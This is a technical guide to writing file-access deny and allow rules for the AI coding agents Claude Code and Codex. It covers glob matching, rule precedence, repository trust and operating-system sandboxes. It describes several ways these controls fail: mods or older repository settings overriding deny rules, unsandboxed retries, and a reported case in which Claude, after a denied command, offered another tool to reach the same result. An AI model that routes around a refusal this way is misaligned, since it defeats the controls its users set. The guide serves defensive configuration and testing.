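Every file here holds a secret except the template `.env.example`, which should stay readable. The table shows which files each rule matches when Alice makes it the only rule in the deny list of the project's settings file.

| Deny rule | Files it catches | What it misses or catches by mistake |
|---|---|---|
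| `Read(./.env)` | `.env` | Misses `services/api/.env` |
| `Read(.env)` | `.env`, `services/api/.env` | Misses `.env.local` and `prod.env` |
| `Read(*.env)` | `.env`, `prod.env`, `services/api/.env` | Misses `.env.local` |
| `Read(.env*)` | `.env`, `.env.local`, `.env.example`, `services/api/.env` | Misses `prod.env`; also blocks the template |
| `Read(secrets/**)` | `secrets/db.txt`, `services/api/secrets/token.txt` | Neither secrets folder |
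| `Read(/secrets/**)` | `secrets/db.txt` | Misses the nested folder; in user settings it would miss both |
| `Read(~/.aws/**)` | `~/.aws/credentials` | Nothing in that folder |
| `Read(/home/alice/.aws/**)` | None | Applies to `home/alice/.aws` inside the project |

The patterns `*.env` and `.env*` select different files. `*.env` matches names that end in `.env`, such as `prod.env`, while `.env*` matches names that begin with `.env`, such as `.env.local`. Neither pattern matches the other's example. `.env*` also matches `.envrc`, a file that some developers use to set environment variables when they enter a folder, and blocking that file is usually desirable.

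No single wildcard pattern in the table separates `.env.local` from `.env.example`. Alice could list the real files:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": [
      "Read(*.env)",
      "Read(.env.local)",
      "Read(**/secrets/**)",
      "Read(~/.aws/**)"
    ]
  }
}
```

This list blocks all seven secret files and leaves the template readable, but it depends on the current file names. If a colleague adds `.env.production` next month, no rule will match it, and nobody will get an error. Denying both `*.env` and `.env*` would block the new file as well, but it would also block the template. Alice can keep the template readable by renaming it to `env.example`, which neither pattern matches. Gitignore also has a `!` prefix for exceptions, though its effect depends on the order of the rules.

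The broad pattern is the better choice where a template file can be renamed. A mistake in it causes a refused read, which is how Saltzer and Schroeder wanted a default to fail.

The table's entry for `Read(*.env)` is worth checking on the version in use because the documentation has changed. The earlier edition of *Configure permissions* listed the pattern as matching files in the current directory only, but Anthropic now describes it as blocking such files at any depth, which is how gitignore treats a pattern without a slash. A developer who relies on it matching files in subdirectories can test it with a dummy file.

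### The same paths in Codex

A Codex permission profile doesn't use gitignore rules. It maps each path to `read`, `write` or `deny`, and names for common locations start with a colon. OpenAI lists these forms:

| Form | Location | Can have nested entries |
|---|---|---|
| `:root` | The whole filesystem | No |
| `:minimal` | System paths that common tools need | No |
| `:workspace_roots` | The session's workspace folders, plus any that the profile adds | Yes |
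| `:tmpdir`, `:slash_tmp` | Temporary folders | No |
| `/absolute/path` | That exact location | Yes |
| `~/path` | A location in the user's home folder | Yes |

Names like `:workspace_roots` make it easier to tell which folders a Codex rule covers. In Claude Code, the meaning of a leading slash depends on the settings file, but readers can't tell that from the pattern. If the profile lists two workspace folders, Codex applies the same nested entries inside each one.

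A profile for Alice's project could look like this:

```toml
default_permissions = "shop"

[permissions.shop]
extends = ":workspace"

[permissions.shop.filesystem]
glob_scan_max_depth = 3
"~/.aws" = "deny"

[permissions.shop.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
"**/*.env" = "deny"
"**/.env.local" = "deny"
"secrets" = "deny"
"services/api/secrets" = "deny"
```

The entry `"secrets"` applies only to the folder at the top of each workspace, so the nested folder needs its own line. A developer who translates a Claude Code policy word for word would leave the nested folder unprotected, because `secrets/**` in a Claude Code deny rule covers both folders.

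The two glob entries find files at several depths. On Linux and Windows, Codex looks for matching files before the sandbox starts, so it may need the depth limit in the profile. The author can instead write out each level: `*.env`, `*/*.env` and `*/*/*.env`. Only the last of these matches `services/api/.env`. With either method, the author needs to know how deeply the project's secrets are nested.

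OpenAI's examples use `**/*.env` for environment files. Like `*.env` in Claude Code, that pattern doesn't match `.env.local`, so anyone who copies the example should add the variants. An exact path with `deny` refuses both reading and writing, but OpenAI describes deny globs as rules against reading, so an exact path is the clearer choice for a file that the agent must not change either. For `read` and `write` entries, OpenAI recommends exact paths or whole subtrees such as `docs/**`, because other globs are less portable between operating systems.

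Codex rejects some mistakes that would otherwise go unnoticed. For example, a nested entry must stay inside its base folder, so Codex rejects `../other-repo`.

### The same paths in Claude Code's sandbox

The paths under `sandbox` in Claude Code's settings file follow the usual Unix convention, in which a single leading slash means an absolute path. The same path can therefore have two meanings within one settings file.

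| Written as | In a Read or Edit rule | In a sandbox setting |
|---|---|---|
| `/tmp/build` | `tmp/build` below a folder that depends on the settings file | The absolute path |
| `//tmp/build` | The absolute path | The absolute path |
| `~/build` | `build` in the home folder | `build` in the home folder |
| `./build` | `build` in the current directory | `build` below a folder that depends on the settings file |

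The last row now depends on which settings file contains the path, instead of the first. Anthropic gives an example that denies sandboxed commands access to the whole home folder and then reopens `.`, meaning the current project. This works in project settings, but in user settings `.` resolves to `~/.claude`, so the project stays blocked. That error is easy to notice because the agent's commands can't open the source code. The error is harder to notice with a `denyRead` entry for `./secrets` in user settings, because the commands run normally and the project's secrets stay readable.

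`//` and `~/` each mean the same thing in both places, and Anthropic confirms this for `//`. Using only these two forms for paths outside the project avoids most of the confusion.

Wildcards also work differently in sandbox paths. On macOS, `*`, `?` and `**` work in all four lists of paths to allow or deny, but on Linux they work in fewer places. An Edit rule on Linux with a wildcard anywhere except in a final `/**` has no effect on sandboxed commands, although it still applies to the file tools. The Config tab of the `/sandbox` panel warns about such rules. Adding the exact paths, or the folder that contains them, to the sandbox's own list fixes the problem.

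A sandbox entry with square brackets, such as `./app/[slug]`, covers the folder with that exact name if the folder exists when the command starts. In every list on macOS, and in the two lists for reading on Linux, the entry also matches folders named with a single letter from the word "slug", such as `app/s`. These extra matches make a deny list block slightly too much, but in an allow list they open folders that the policy's author never meant to open. Anthropic advises renaming any of those folders that commands shouldn't reach.

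Curly braces are ordinary characters in these settings. Many shells expand `~/data/{keys,tokens}` into two paths, but the sandbox treats it as one path to a folder named `{keys,tokens}`, so the policy author has to write separate entries for `~/data/keys` and `~/data/tokens`.

### Rules that match nothing

Some entries look like protection and have no effect. Claude Code accepts several of them without an error.

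| Entry | What happens | What to write instead |
|---|---|---|
| `Write(docs/**)`, `NotebookEdit(docs/**)` or `MultiEdit(docs/**)` | Claude Code accepts the rule but never matches an edit against it | `Edit(docs/**)` |
| `Glob(docs/**)` | Claude Code accepts the rule but never matches a read against it | `Read(docs/**)` |
| `Read(file_path:.env)` | Claude Code ignores the rule and warns at startup | `Read(.env)` |
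| A line in `.claudeignore` | Claude Code ignores the file | A Read deny rule |
| A Codex profile alongside an older `sandbox_mode` setting | Codex uses the older setting | Remove `sandbox_mode` |

Claude Code checks path permissions only against Read and Edit rules, so putting `Write(secrets/**)` in a deny list, as in the first row, does not protect the folder. This is the easiest mistake to make, because Write is a real tool. A bare `Write`, without a path, does work, but it removes the whole tool.

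Freitag, a developer and security practitioner, found an earlier version of this problem when he tested Claude Code's rules by hand in 2025. He had assumed that a rule for Write would also cover Edit. It didn't, although a rule for Edit did cover Write. He also found that the agent could still write to a file after he denied Read on it. Anthropic has since changed this last behaviour, so a Read deny rule now blocks the Edit and Write tools on the same path, even when the file doesn't exist yet. It still doesn't cover NotebookEdit, the tool for editing Jupyter notebooks. Anthropic recommends adding an Edit deny rule for any path that no tool should change.

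Codex normally uses its older settings instead of the permission profile if `sandbox_mode` appears in any configuration file it loads, or if the user passes the `--sandbox` option. Every `deny` line in the profile then stops applying, even if the profile contains no mistake. However, if an organisation manages a list of permitted profiles, that list makes Codex use profiles.

Typing errors can also remove rules. Claude Code's settings files are strict JSON, so a comment or a trailing comma is an error, and Claude Code may skip the whole file. If only one rule is malformed, Claude Code skips that rule and keeps the rest. In an interactive session, the developer sees a message about either problem. A run started with `-p`, the option for scripts and automated jobs, shows no dialog and usually continues without the broken part, so the error can go unnoticed.

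### Testing a rule with a dummy file

A developer can find most of these faults in a few minutes by asking the agent to read dummy files instead of real secrets.

1. Create a scratch project with the same folder layout as the real one and copy the project's settings file into it. Add dummy files with the names that the rules should catch, each containing a line such as `DUMMY=1`. Include one file at the top, one in a nested folder, and one that should stay readable, such as `.env.example`.
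2. For a folder in the home directory, add a dummy file next to the real ones. If the rule is `Read(~/.aws/**)`, a file called `~/.aws/rule-test.txt` will test it without involving the credentials.
3. Start Claude Code in the scratch project and run `/status`, which lists the settings files that it loaded. The `/permissions` command lists each rule with the file it came from, and `claude doctor` lists any entries that Claude Code rejected.
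4. Ask Claude to open each dummy file with the Read tool. Compare the results with a list, written beforehand, of which files should open.
5. If people also start sessions in subfolders, repeat the test from one of them. Then delete the dummy files.

The dummy files have to exist before the test, because an error about a missing file can be mistaken for a refusal. The developer should also check whether a refusal came from the harness or the model, since the model may decline to open a file called `.env` out of caution, regardless of the rule. A rule has matched if the harness returns an error like the one Freitag got when testing `Read(**/.env)`, which began "Permission to read", followed by the path.

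Freitag also noticed that Claude may look for another way to do a task after a refusal. When he denied the `touch` command, which creates empty files, Claude offered to use the Write tool instead. So during a test, the model may read a dummy file's contents through another tool even though the Read rule worked. The developer can check the record of tool calls to see which tool succeeded and therefore which rule is missing.

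Allow rules need a different test. Claude Code can normally read files inside the working directory without approval, so a successful read there doesn't show that a Read allow rule matched. For an Edit allow rule, the developer can switch to Manual mode and ask for a change to a dummy file. If the edit goes ahead without a prompt, and no earlier approval in that session covers it, the rule matched. A request to edit a file just outside the pattern should then produce a prompt.

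To test a path in the sandbox settings, Claude has to run the command itself. According to Anthropic, a command the user types at Claude Code's `!` prompt usually runs outside the sandbox, so it would succeed even if the rule were correct. The test should use a small script that opens the dummy file. A plain `cat` wouldn't show whether the sandbox or a Read rule blocked it, because Claude Code checks its Read rules against that command before running it. If the script fails and Claude asks to retry it outside the sandbox, the developer should decline.

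The scratch project is worth keeping so that the test can be repeated after updates, because Claude Code's path matching changes between versions. Until version 2.1.224, for example, a sandbox entry that ended in a slash, such as `~/.aws/`, could fail to block the folder. Anthropic reports that Claude Code now removes the slash, so `~/.aws/` and `~/.aws` cover the same files. Before that update, an entry with the slash looked correct in the settings file, and only an attempt to read something in the folder would have revealed the fault.

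## How rules combine, and how to build a policy that denies by default

A file often matches more than one rule. Suppose Alice keeps private papers in `~/Documents` but wants an agent to use one folder there, `~/Documents/codex`. She writes one rule that denies `~/Documents` and another that permits `~/Documents/codex`. A file in `~/Documents/codex` matches both rules, and whether the agent can open it depends on which rule takes precedence in that product.

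### Four ways to choose between rules

Claude Code's permission rules go by the kind of rule:

1. If any deny rule matches, refuse the call.
2. Otherwise, if any ask rule matches, prompt the user.
3. Otherwise, if any allow rule matches, run the call.
4. Otherwise, let the permission mode decide.

A more specific rule gets no priority over a broader one. In Anthropic's example, a deny rule for `Bash(aws *)` blocks `aws s3 ls` even when an allow rule names that exact command. Docker's agent checks allow rules before ask rules, so if Alice sets an allow rule for `git*` and an ask rule for `git push*`, the agent pushes without asking. Docker tells users to narrow or remove the allow rule in that case.

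Codex's permission profiles go by the path:

1. Find every entry that covers the file.
2. Apply the most specific one, which is the entry with the narrowest path.
3. If two entries name the same path, `deny` beats `write`, and `write` beats `read`.

A third method, common in network firewalls, is to read the rules from top to bottom and apply the first one that matches. The fourth is to read all of them and apply the last one that matches. Git does this with `.gitignore`, except that once a pattern has excluded a whole folder, a later pattern can't bring back a file inside it.

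The table shows what happens to a note in `~/Documents/codex` under each method. A file elsewhere in `~/Documents` stays closed in every case.

| Method | Deny rule written first | Permit rule written first |
|---|---|---|
| Deny, then ask, then allow (Claude Code's permission rules) | Refused | Refused |
| Most specific path (Codex profiles) | Permitted | Permitted |
| First match | Refused | Permitted |
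| Last match | Permitted | Refused |
| Last match with Git's folder restriction | Refused | Refused |

OpenAI uses this pair of folders as an example, with `"~/Documents" = "deny"` and `"~/Documents/codex" = "write"`. *Codex CLI Split Permissions* (Vaughan, 2026) nests entries further, allowing writes to `/repo`, denying access to `/repo/secrets`, and allowing reads of `/repo/secrets/public-keys`. Vaughan explains that on Linux, Codex applies entries from broadest to narrowest, so each narrower entry overrides part of the one before it. In effect, the last matching entry applies, and Codex sets the order itself.

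Claude Code's method makes changes predictable. A new deny rule can only remove access, and a new allow rule can never restore access that a deny rule removes, so a reader who finds a matching deny rule can stop looking. With this method, though, Alice can't deny a folder and permit part of it. Codex lets her do that, but one added line can restore access to a folder that another line denies, so she has to compare all the entries that cover a file. It's also unclear which pattern is "most specific" when two patterns overlap and neither contains the other. For example, both `docs/**` and `**/*.env` match `docs/prod.env`. Alice can use a dummy file to test what Codex does with such a pair.

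### The sandbox follows a different rule

Claude Code's shell sandbox doesn't follow the deny-first order for read paths. According to a University of Vermont page updated in August 2026, `allowRead` overrides `denyRead`, but according to Anthropic's documentation, the entry with the narrower path applies.

Both accounts give the same result if Alice denies `~/` and then allows access to her project. They differ if she then denies `./secrets` inside the project. On the University of Vermont's account, the permission for the project would override that denial, and commands could read the secrets. On Anthropic's account, they couldn't, because `./secrets` is the narrower path. Anthropic makes Claude Code, so the policy below relies on its account. The two pages may describe different versions, which is a reason to test these rules on the version in use.

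One settings file can contain rules that combine in two different ways. A deny rule for `Read(~/Documents/**)` blocks the Read tool from every folder inside `~/Documents`, even one that an allow rule covers. In the sandbox settings, denying `~/Documents` and allowing a folder inside it would leave that folder open to shell commands.

### What an exclamation mark can reopen

Claude Code's deny and ask rules do have a limited form of exception. A pattern that starts with `!` removes the files it matches from the rules listed before it. This solves the problem Alice had with her template file, `.env.example`:

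```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": [
      "Read(*.env)",
      "Read(.env*)",
      "Read(!.env.example)"
    ]
  }
}
```

The first two rules deny access to all of Alice's environment files, and the third allows access to the template again, so the agent can read it like any other project file. If she moved the third rule to the top, it would have no effect.

Anthropic describes several things that a `!` pattern can't do:

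- It can't reopen part of a folder that a rule blocks as a whole. After `Read(secrets/**)`, the rule `Read(!secrets/public/**)` changes nothing.
- It can't reach rules that start with `/`, `~/` or `//`. Claude Code measures every `!` pattern from the current directory, so `Read(!~/notes/public/**)` removes nothing from `Read(~/notes/**)`.
- It can't cancel a rule from another source. A `Read(!.env)` in project settings has no effect on a `Read(./.env)` in user or managed settings.

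These limits mean that `!` is useful for exempting a harmless file name, but it can't express Alice's rule about `~/Documents`.

### Rules from several files

Alice may have her own settings, her team's settings and her employer's settings on one machine. Anthropic ranks the sources for Claude Code in this order, with the highest first:

1. Managed settings, which an organisation deploys.
2. Settings passed on the command line for one session.
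3. Local project settings, which belong to one developer.
4. Shared project settings, which the team commits to the repository.
5. User settings, which apply to all of one developer's projects.

For a setting with a single value, such as the choice of model, Claude Code uses the highest-ranking source that sets it. It combines settings that are lists, including permission rules, so a deny rule from any source beats an allow rule from any other. If Alice denies `Read(~/.aws/**)` in her user settings, an allow rule in her local project settings can't override it, even though local settings rank higher. She would have to narrow the deny rule.

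Because lists combine, developers can also add their own allow rules, so an employer's allow list isn't a limit. An organisation that wants a limit can turn on `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly`, which makes managed settings the only source of permission rules. The sandbox needs a separate setting, `allowManagedReadPathsOnly`, which makes Claude Code ignore `allowRead` entries from outside managed settings. Without it, if managed settings deny reading `~/` and a developer adds `~/.aws` to `allowRead`, shell commands can read the AWS keys because the developer's entry is narrower.

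Single-value settings need more care, because a repository's settings file overrides the user's own. For example, if a user sets `disableAllHooks` to stop hooks from running, a repository can set it back to false. Anthropic has made exceptions for some of the settings where an override would do the most harm. Before version 2.1.257, a repository's file could start sessions in `bypassPermissions` mode, which skips the permission prompts. Before version 2.1.285, it could also override a user's ban on running commands outside the sandbox.

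Codex combines layers differently. According to OpenAI, a higher layer can add entries to a profile or replace existing ones. If an organisation's configuration and Alice's each add a workspace folder to a profile called `server`, Codex uses both folders. But a higher layer could also replace a lower layer's `deny` entry with `read`. For limits that users shouldn't change, an organisation can define profiles in a managed file and list the ones people may select. Codex refuses any profile not on that list, including those OpenAI adds in later versions.

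### Refusals that later checks can't lift

A tool call may pass through rules, a permission mode, a hook, a classifier and a prompt before it runs. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, sets out what should stay true as a call moves through these checks. The paper lists 30 decisions that the builder of a harness has to make, with conditions that a test can verify. Three of the conditions concern how rules combine:

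- The harness decides on deny rules, protected paths and requests to leave the sandbox before it consults the mode, a hook, an automatic checker or the user.
- No later layer can turn a refusal or an ask rule into permission.
- An allow rule in a project's file takes effect only after the user has trusted the folder.

The condition about later layers matters most to someone writing a policy, because without it a deny rule is only a default that another component may change. Joshi lists ways this happens: a hook approves a call that a rule denies, a saved "always allow" still applies after a newer deny rule is added, or a project's file widens access through a setting that isn't an allow rule, such as an extra directory.

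The evidence comes mainly from Crewroom, Joshi's own harness. Tests there found no case in which a later layer lifted a refusal, and none in which a project's file granted access before the user trusted the folder. Crewroom failed the condition that refusals be decided first, and the paper doesn't publish details of that failure. Joshi also scored the harness without a second assessor. The paper can't show how often other harnesses meet these conditions, but it gives a way to test them. A tester combines each kind of rule with each mode and each hook answer, then checks that the strongest refusal always wins.

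Claude Code's hooks meet the condition about later layers. A `PreToolUse` hook is a program the user registers to check tool calls before they run. According to Anthropic, if a hook approves a call, a deny rule still blocks it and an ask rule still prompts the user. A hook can also block a call that an allow rule permits.

Mods are an exception. A mod is a plugin that runs its own code inside Claude Code and can respond to a call after the hooks have run. Deny rules hold against mods by default on a machine with managed settings or in a session that uses a Team or Enterprise login. Otherwise, a mod can approve a call that a deny rule refuses. The mod's authority comes from the user, who chose to install it, but an individual developer can depend on deny rules only if the mods on that machine don't override them.

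An allow rule can also weaken the sandbox. When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may ask to run it again outside. Anthropic warns that an allow rule matching the command also approves this retry, without a prompt. The policy for the failing test at the start allowed `Bash(npm test)`, which runs unread code. Even with a sandbox added, that command could fail inside it and then rerun outside without a prompt. Joshi sets a stricter condition, that a saved approval to leave the sandbox should match only the identical command. A wildcard rule such as `Bash(curl *)` matches many more. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false removes the retry.

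### Rules that arrive with a repository

A team can commit a settings file so that everyone gets the same rules, but this means a stranger's repository can also contain rules. If Claude Code applied them all immediately, a stranger could allow every shell command to run on the user's machine without approval.

Claude Code therefore doesn't apply a project's allow rules or additional directories until the user accepts a trust dialog for the folder. The dialog lists both. Deny and ask rules apply immediately because, as Anthropic explains, "they only restrict". A hostile deny rule might stop the agent from reading a script that the user wants it to inspect, but it can't give the script any access.

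This reasoning depends on deny rules only ever blocking access. A `!` pattern in the deny list can undo a denial, but only one from the same source. Without that limit, a repository could restore access to `.env` files the user had denied, using a rule that Claude Code applies before the user has trusted the repository.

A developer's local settings file normally skips the trust step, since the developer wrote it. But a repository could include a file with the same name, so if Git tracks the file, or if `.claude` is a symlink, Claude Code treats the rules as the repository's and waits for the user to trust the folder. Claude Code has to run Git to check whether the file is tracked, and it doesn't do that in a folder the user hasn't yet trusted. This is a sensible precaution, because a repository's Git configuration can name programs for Git to run.

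Claude Code stores trust for the repository's root folder, not for a particular version of the settings file. An allow rule added in a later commit would therefore presumably take effect without a new trust decision, so changes to `.claude/settings.json` deserve the same review as changes to code. Runs with `claude -p` never show the trust dialog. For an unfamiliar repository, Anthropic suggests adding `--setting-sources user`, which makes Claude Code ignore the project's settings files, including any useful deny rules in them.

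Waiting for trust causes little inconvenience. Joshi notes that someone who relied on a repository's allow rules will see a prompt for each command until they trust the folder or write their own rules.

### A complete policy in five steps

A policy that denies by default starts with everything closed and opens what the task needs:

1. Deny the whole disk, or at least the home folder.
2. Restore read access to the programs and system files that commands need to start.
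3. Open the workspace.
4. Close the secrets inside the workspace.
5. Make the protected paths in the workspace read-only.

Alice's project, `~/code/shop`, is written in JavaScript. She runs Node, the program that executes JavaScript outside a browser, from `~/.nvm`. She has renamed her template to `env.example` so that broad patterns for environment files don't match it. In Codex, her profile looks like this:

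```toml
default_permissions = "shop"

[permissions.shop]
extends = ":workspace"        # step 3, and part of step 5

[permissions.shop.filesystem]
glob_scan_max_depth = 3
":root" = "deny"              # step 1
":minimal" = "read"           # step 2
"~/.nvm" = "read"
"~/.gitconfig" = "read"
":slash_tmp" = "deny"

[permissions.shop.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
"**/*.env" = "deny"           # step 4
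"**/.env*" = "deny"
"secrets" = "deny"
"services/api/secrets" = "deny"
".vscode" = "read"            # step 5
".idea" = "read"
".devcontainer" = "read"
".github/workflows" = "read"
".claude" = "read"
```

The order of the lines doesn't matter, because Codex applies the most specific entry. A few files show how the steps work together:

| File | Entries that cover it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `~/.aws/credentials` | `:root` | Denied, although no entry names it |
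| `~/.nvm/nvm.sh` | `:root`, `~/.nvm` | Readable |
| `~/code/shop/services/api/orders.js` | `:root`, the workspace | Writable |
| `~/code/shop/services/api/.env` | `:root`, the workspace, the two patterns for environment files | Denied |
| `~/code/shop/.vscode/tasks.json` | `:root`, the workspace, `.vscode` | Readable |

The core of the profile follows an example in OpenAI's documentation, which also extends `:workspace`, denies `:root` and restores `:minimal`. That example denies access to both temporary folders. Alice denies access to the shared `/tmp` but keeps the `$TMPDIR` folder available because her test program writes there. After checking that `~/.gitconfig` contains no token, she restores access to it because, as Joshi found, hiding Git's global configuration can make every Git command fail.

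The `.claude` entry is there because Alice uses both agents. Codex's built-in list protects Codex's settings but not Claude Code's, and Claude Code's sandbox protects its own settings but not Codex's. Without an extra rule, either agent could edit the other's settings.

For Claude Code, Alice might start with a deny rule for `Read(~/**)` and an allow rule for her project. That would fail, because the project is inside her home folder and no allow rule can reopen it. She needs settings outside the deny and allow lists. This is the project's `.claude/settings.json`:

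```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "defaultMode": "dontAsk",
    "blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories": true,
    "allow": ["Edit(services/**)"],
    "deny": [
      "Read(*.env)",
      "Read(.env*)",
      "Read(**/secrets/**)",
      "Edit(.github/workflows/**)",
      "Edit(.devcontainer/**)",
      "Edit(.codex/**)"
    ]
  },
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
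    "filesystem": {
      "denyRead": ["~/"],
      "allowRead": [".", "~/.nvm", "~/.gitconfig"]
    }
  }
}
```

The file blocks reads of the home folder with two settings, `blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories` for the file tools and `denyRead` for shell commands. System folders stay readable, so step 2 only has to restore access to Node and the Git configuration. `blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories` also applies to shell commands, with its own exceptions, so Alice should ask Claude to run `npm test` and confirm that Node still starts.

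In `dontAsk` mode, Claude Code refuses any call that would otherwise prompt the user for approval. The file tools can then read the project, apart from its secrets, and edit only the `services` folder. Shell commands run without approval if they stay in the sandbox, where they can write to most of the project. A stricter policy would set `autoAllowBashIfSandboxed` to false and list each permitted command.

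The policy has no ask rules, since nobody would see the prompts. Alice therefore denies edits to CI workflows and makes those changes herself. Claude Code's sandbox already protects the editor folders, Git hooks and its own settings, so step 5 adds only what the built-in list leaves out.

If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it by default, but `failIfUnavailable` makes Claude Code exit instead. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false disables the retry described earlier. Codex is safer here without extra configuration. OpenAI states that Codex refuses to run a command on macOS when the sandbox can't enforce the chosen policy, and also refuses unsupported combinations of paths on Linux and Windows.

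Published policies also need checking. makandra's *Restricting Claude Code's sandbox configuration* recommends a similar policy but puts it in user settings. The updated list of reopened paths includes `.`, which Anthropic says means `~/.claude` in that file, so the project would stay closed on the current version. The policy also turns on `allowAllUnixSockets`, which lets commands connect to Docker and ssh-agent. Jiangren's *Claude Code Sandboxing* puts its policy in the project's settings file, where `.` means the project, but it relies on sandbox paths to close the home folder, and those don't stop the Read tool.

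### When a new kind of secret appears

The previous policy for Claude Code was a deny list that left the home folder open except for `~/.ssh`, `~/.aws` and other known sensitive paths. Suppose Alice installs a tool for a new hosting service that stores a token in `~/.config/newhost`. Under the deny list, the agent can read the token until someone adds a rule, and nothing prompts anyone to add it. The policy that denies by default already blocks the agent from reading the token. If the agent needs the tool, the tool fails, and Alice has to decide whether to open the folder.

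The two approaches respond differently to other changes as well:

| Change | Deny list for the home folder | Home folder closed by default |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool stores a token there | Readable until someone adds a rule | Closed |
| Alice installs a new programming language there | Works | Fails until someone opens its folder |
| Someone misspells an entry | A secret may stay readable | A needed folder stays closed |
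| Someone writes an entry that is too broad | A needed folder is closed | A secret may become readable |
| A colleague adds `prod.env.bak` to the project | Readable | Readable |

The table supports Saltzer and Schroeder's preference for lists of permissions when an entry is missing or misspelt, but not when it is too broad. If Alice allows access to all of `~/.config` to make one tool work, she also exposes the GitHub token in `~/.config/gh`, and she may not notice because every command succeeds. When a command fails under a strict policy, she should therefore allow access only to the exact file or folder it needs, and make that access read-only if that is enough.

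The backup file in the last row stays readable because both policies leave the workspace readable and deny access to secrets there by name. `prod.env.bak` neither begins nor ends with `.env`, so neither pattern matches it. Joshi distinguishes secrets identified by place, such as a folder of login keys, from secrets identified by name, such as an environment file in a project. Rules for places can cover files that don't exist yet, while rules for names miss copies with endings such as `.bak` or `(1)`. Alice can reduce the problem by moving the project's secrets from the workspace to a part of the home folder that the policy denies by default.

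A few explicit deny rules are still worth keeping in a policy that denies by default, in case someone later allows too much. If a Codex profile contains `"~/.ssh" = "deny"` and a colleague adds `"~" = "read"`, the agent still can't read the SSH keys, because the rule for the narrower path takes precedence. In Claude Code, `Read(~/.ssh/**)` in the deny rules of Alice's user settings blocks the Read tool from opening the keys in every project, even if a project's settings file turns off the block on reads outside the project.

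## Where a rule is enforced: file tools, shell commands and the operating system

Alice's settings for Claude Code include the deny rule `Read(.env*)`, which covers the database password in `services/api/.env`. The harness can enforce this rule by checking the path in a tool call and the text of a shell command, and the operating system can enforce it by checking each time a process tries to open the file. These three checks use different information, so a request that passes one may fail another.

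### One denied file at three checks

Suppose Claude calls the Read tool on `services/api/.env`. The call contains the path as a separate field. The harness resolves the path, finds the matching deny rule and returns an error without opening the file. If no rule had matched, the harness would have confirmed that the path still led to the location it had checked, then opened the file itself.

A Grep call is harder to check because it names a folder and can return results from any file inside it. Anthropic describes Claude Code's enforcement of Read rules as a "best-effort attempt" for Grep, Glob, files that the user mentions with `@` in a prompt, and text selected in a connected editor. A file's contents can reach the model through each of these, so each needs its own check. Claude Code has applied Read deny rules to the listings of folders mentioned with `@` only since version 2.1.290.

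When Claude tries to run `cat services/api/.env`, the harness receives a line of text. Claude Code splits the line into separate commands, removes certain wrappers such as `timeout`, and identifies the file that `cat` reads. It then applies the Read rule to that file, as it would for the Read tool. It also checks any file that the line uses for input or output through `<` or `>`. The harness can't check `npm test` against the rule because that command names no file.

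The test program can open the file only through the operating system's kernel. The kernel doesn't receive Claude's command, but it can check the path and the kind of access requested against the process's limits. When Claude Code's sandbox is on, those limits include the Read deny rules, so the kernel blocks the request. This happens whatever language the program uses and however many other programs ran between Claude's command and this one.

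| What Claude does | Path check in the harness | Command-text check | Operating-system sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls Read on the file | Refuses | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| Runs `cat` on the file | Doesn't apply | Refuses | Would refuse |
| Runs a recursive search of `services` | Doesn't apply | Finds no match | Refuses this file |
| Runs `npm test` | Doesn't apply | Finds no match | Refuses |

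The operating system's check has gaps too. It can't block `git push` while allowing `git fetch`, because both exchange data with the same server. It also doesn't protect the password if Alice copies `.env` to `notes.txt`, because the copy is an ordinary project file.

### Why a rule on command text is not a boundary

Anthropic says that a deny or ask rule for Bash covers the form of a command that Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program". A shell is a programming language, so two lines can do the same thing with little text in common, and a rule written for one won't match the other.

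A command's text also leaves out much of what determines its effect. For example, Claude can edit the configuration that defines what `npm test` runs. Environment variables and settings files can change what a familiar command does.

A broad allow rule is risky for a program whose purpose is to run other programs. Anthropic's example is devbox, which runs commands in a prepared development environment. The rule `Bash(devbox run *)` allows any command after `run`, including one that deletes the project. A rule that also names the inner command, such as `Bash(devbox run npm test)`, is safer.

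If a line contains several commands, Claude Code runs it without a prompt only if every command is approved, and it blocks the whole line if a deny rule matches any of them. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user about a line it can't fully parse, and it always asks about one longer than 10,000 characters. These precautions make allow rules fairly strict. They do less for deny rules, because a command written in a form the deny rule doesn't match is still checked only against the other rules and the permission mode. In a mode that approves most commands, it will probably run.

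Text rules are still useful for distinctions the operating system can't make, such as singling out `git push` for approval. UT Austin's slides separate what an agent can touch, which the sandbox controls, from when it must ask. Claude Code partly follows this division. With the sandbox on and default settings, an ask rule for `git push` still produces a prompt, but an ask rule for all of Bash usually doesn't, because the sandbox takes its place.

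### How Seatbelt, bubblewrap and Landlock express file rules

Claude Code and Codex both use Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Codex can also fall back on Landlock, which is part of the Linux kernel. All three restrict a process and the processes it starts, but they describe files in different ways.

Seatbelt uses a written profile. A rule in the profile can name one path, a folder with everything below it, or a regular expression, which is a pattern for text. These two rules deny a folder and every file whose name ends in `.env`:

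```
(deny file-read* (subpath "/Users/alice/.aws"))
(deny file-read* (regex #"/[^/]*\.env$"))
```

The kernel checks each path against the profile when a process tries to use it, so the second rule also covers files that don't exist yet.

Bubblewrap gives a process its own view of the file system. The view starts out empty, and the program that sets up the sandbox mounts files and folders into it, either read-only or writable. It can also mount something empty over a file to hide it. In simplified form, a command for Alice's project might be:

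```
bwrap --ro-bind / / \
      --bind ~/code/shop ~/code/shop \
      --ro-bind /dev/null ~/code/shop/services/api/.env \
      npm test
```

The first option makes the whole disk readable, the second makes the project writable, and the third covers the password file with `/dev/null`, a special file with no contents. Each option takes an actual path, so bubblewrap can't accept a pattern such as `**/*.env` directly.

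Landlock rules can allow access to a path but cannot deny it. Each rule names a file hierarchy and the actions that a process may perform there (Salaün, *Landlock*, 2026). The program lists the kinds of action to control, and the kernel refuses those actions wherever no rule allows them. A program can also add further sets of rules, called layers. The kernel permits an action on a file only if every layer has a rule that allows the action and covers the file or a folder above it.

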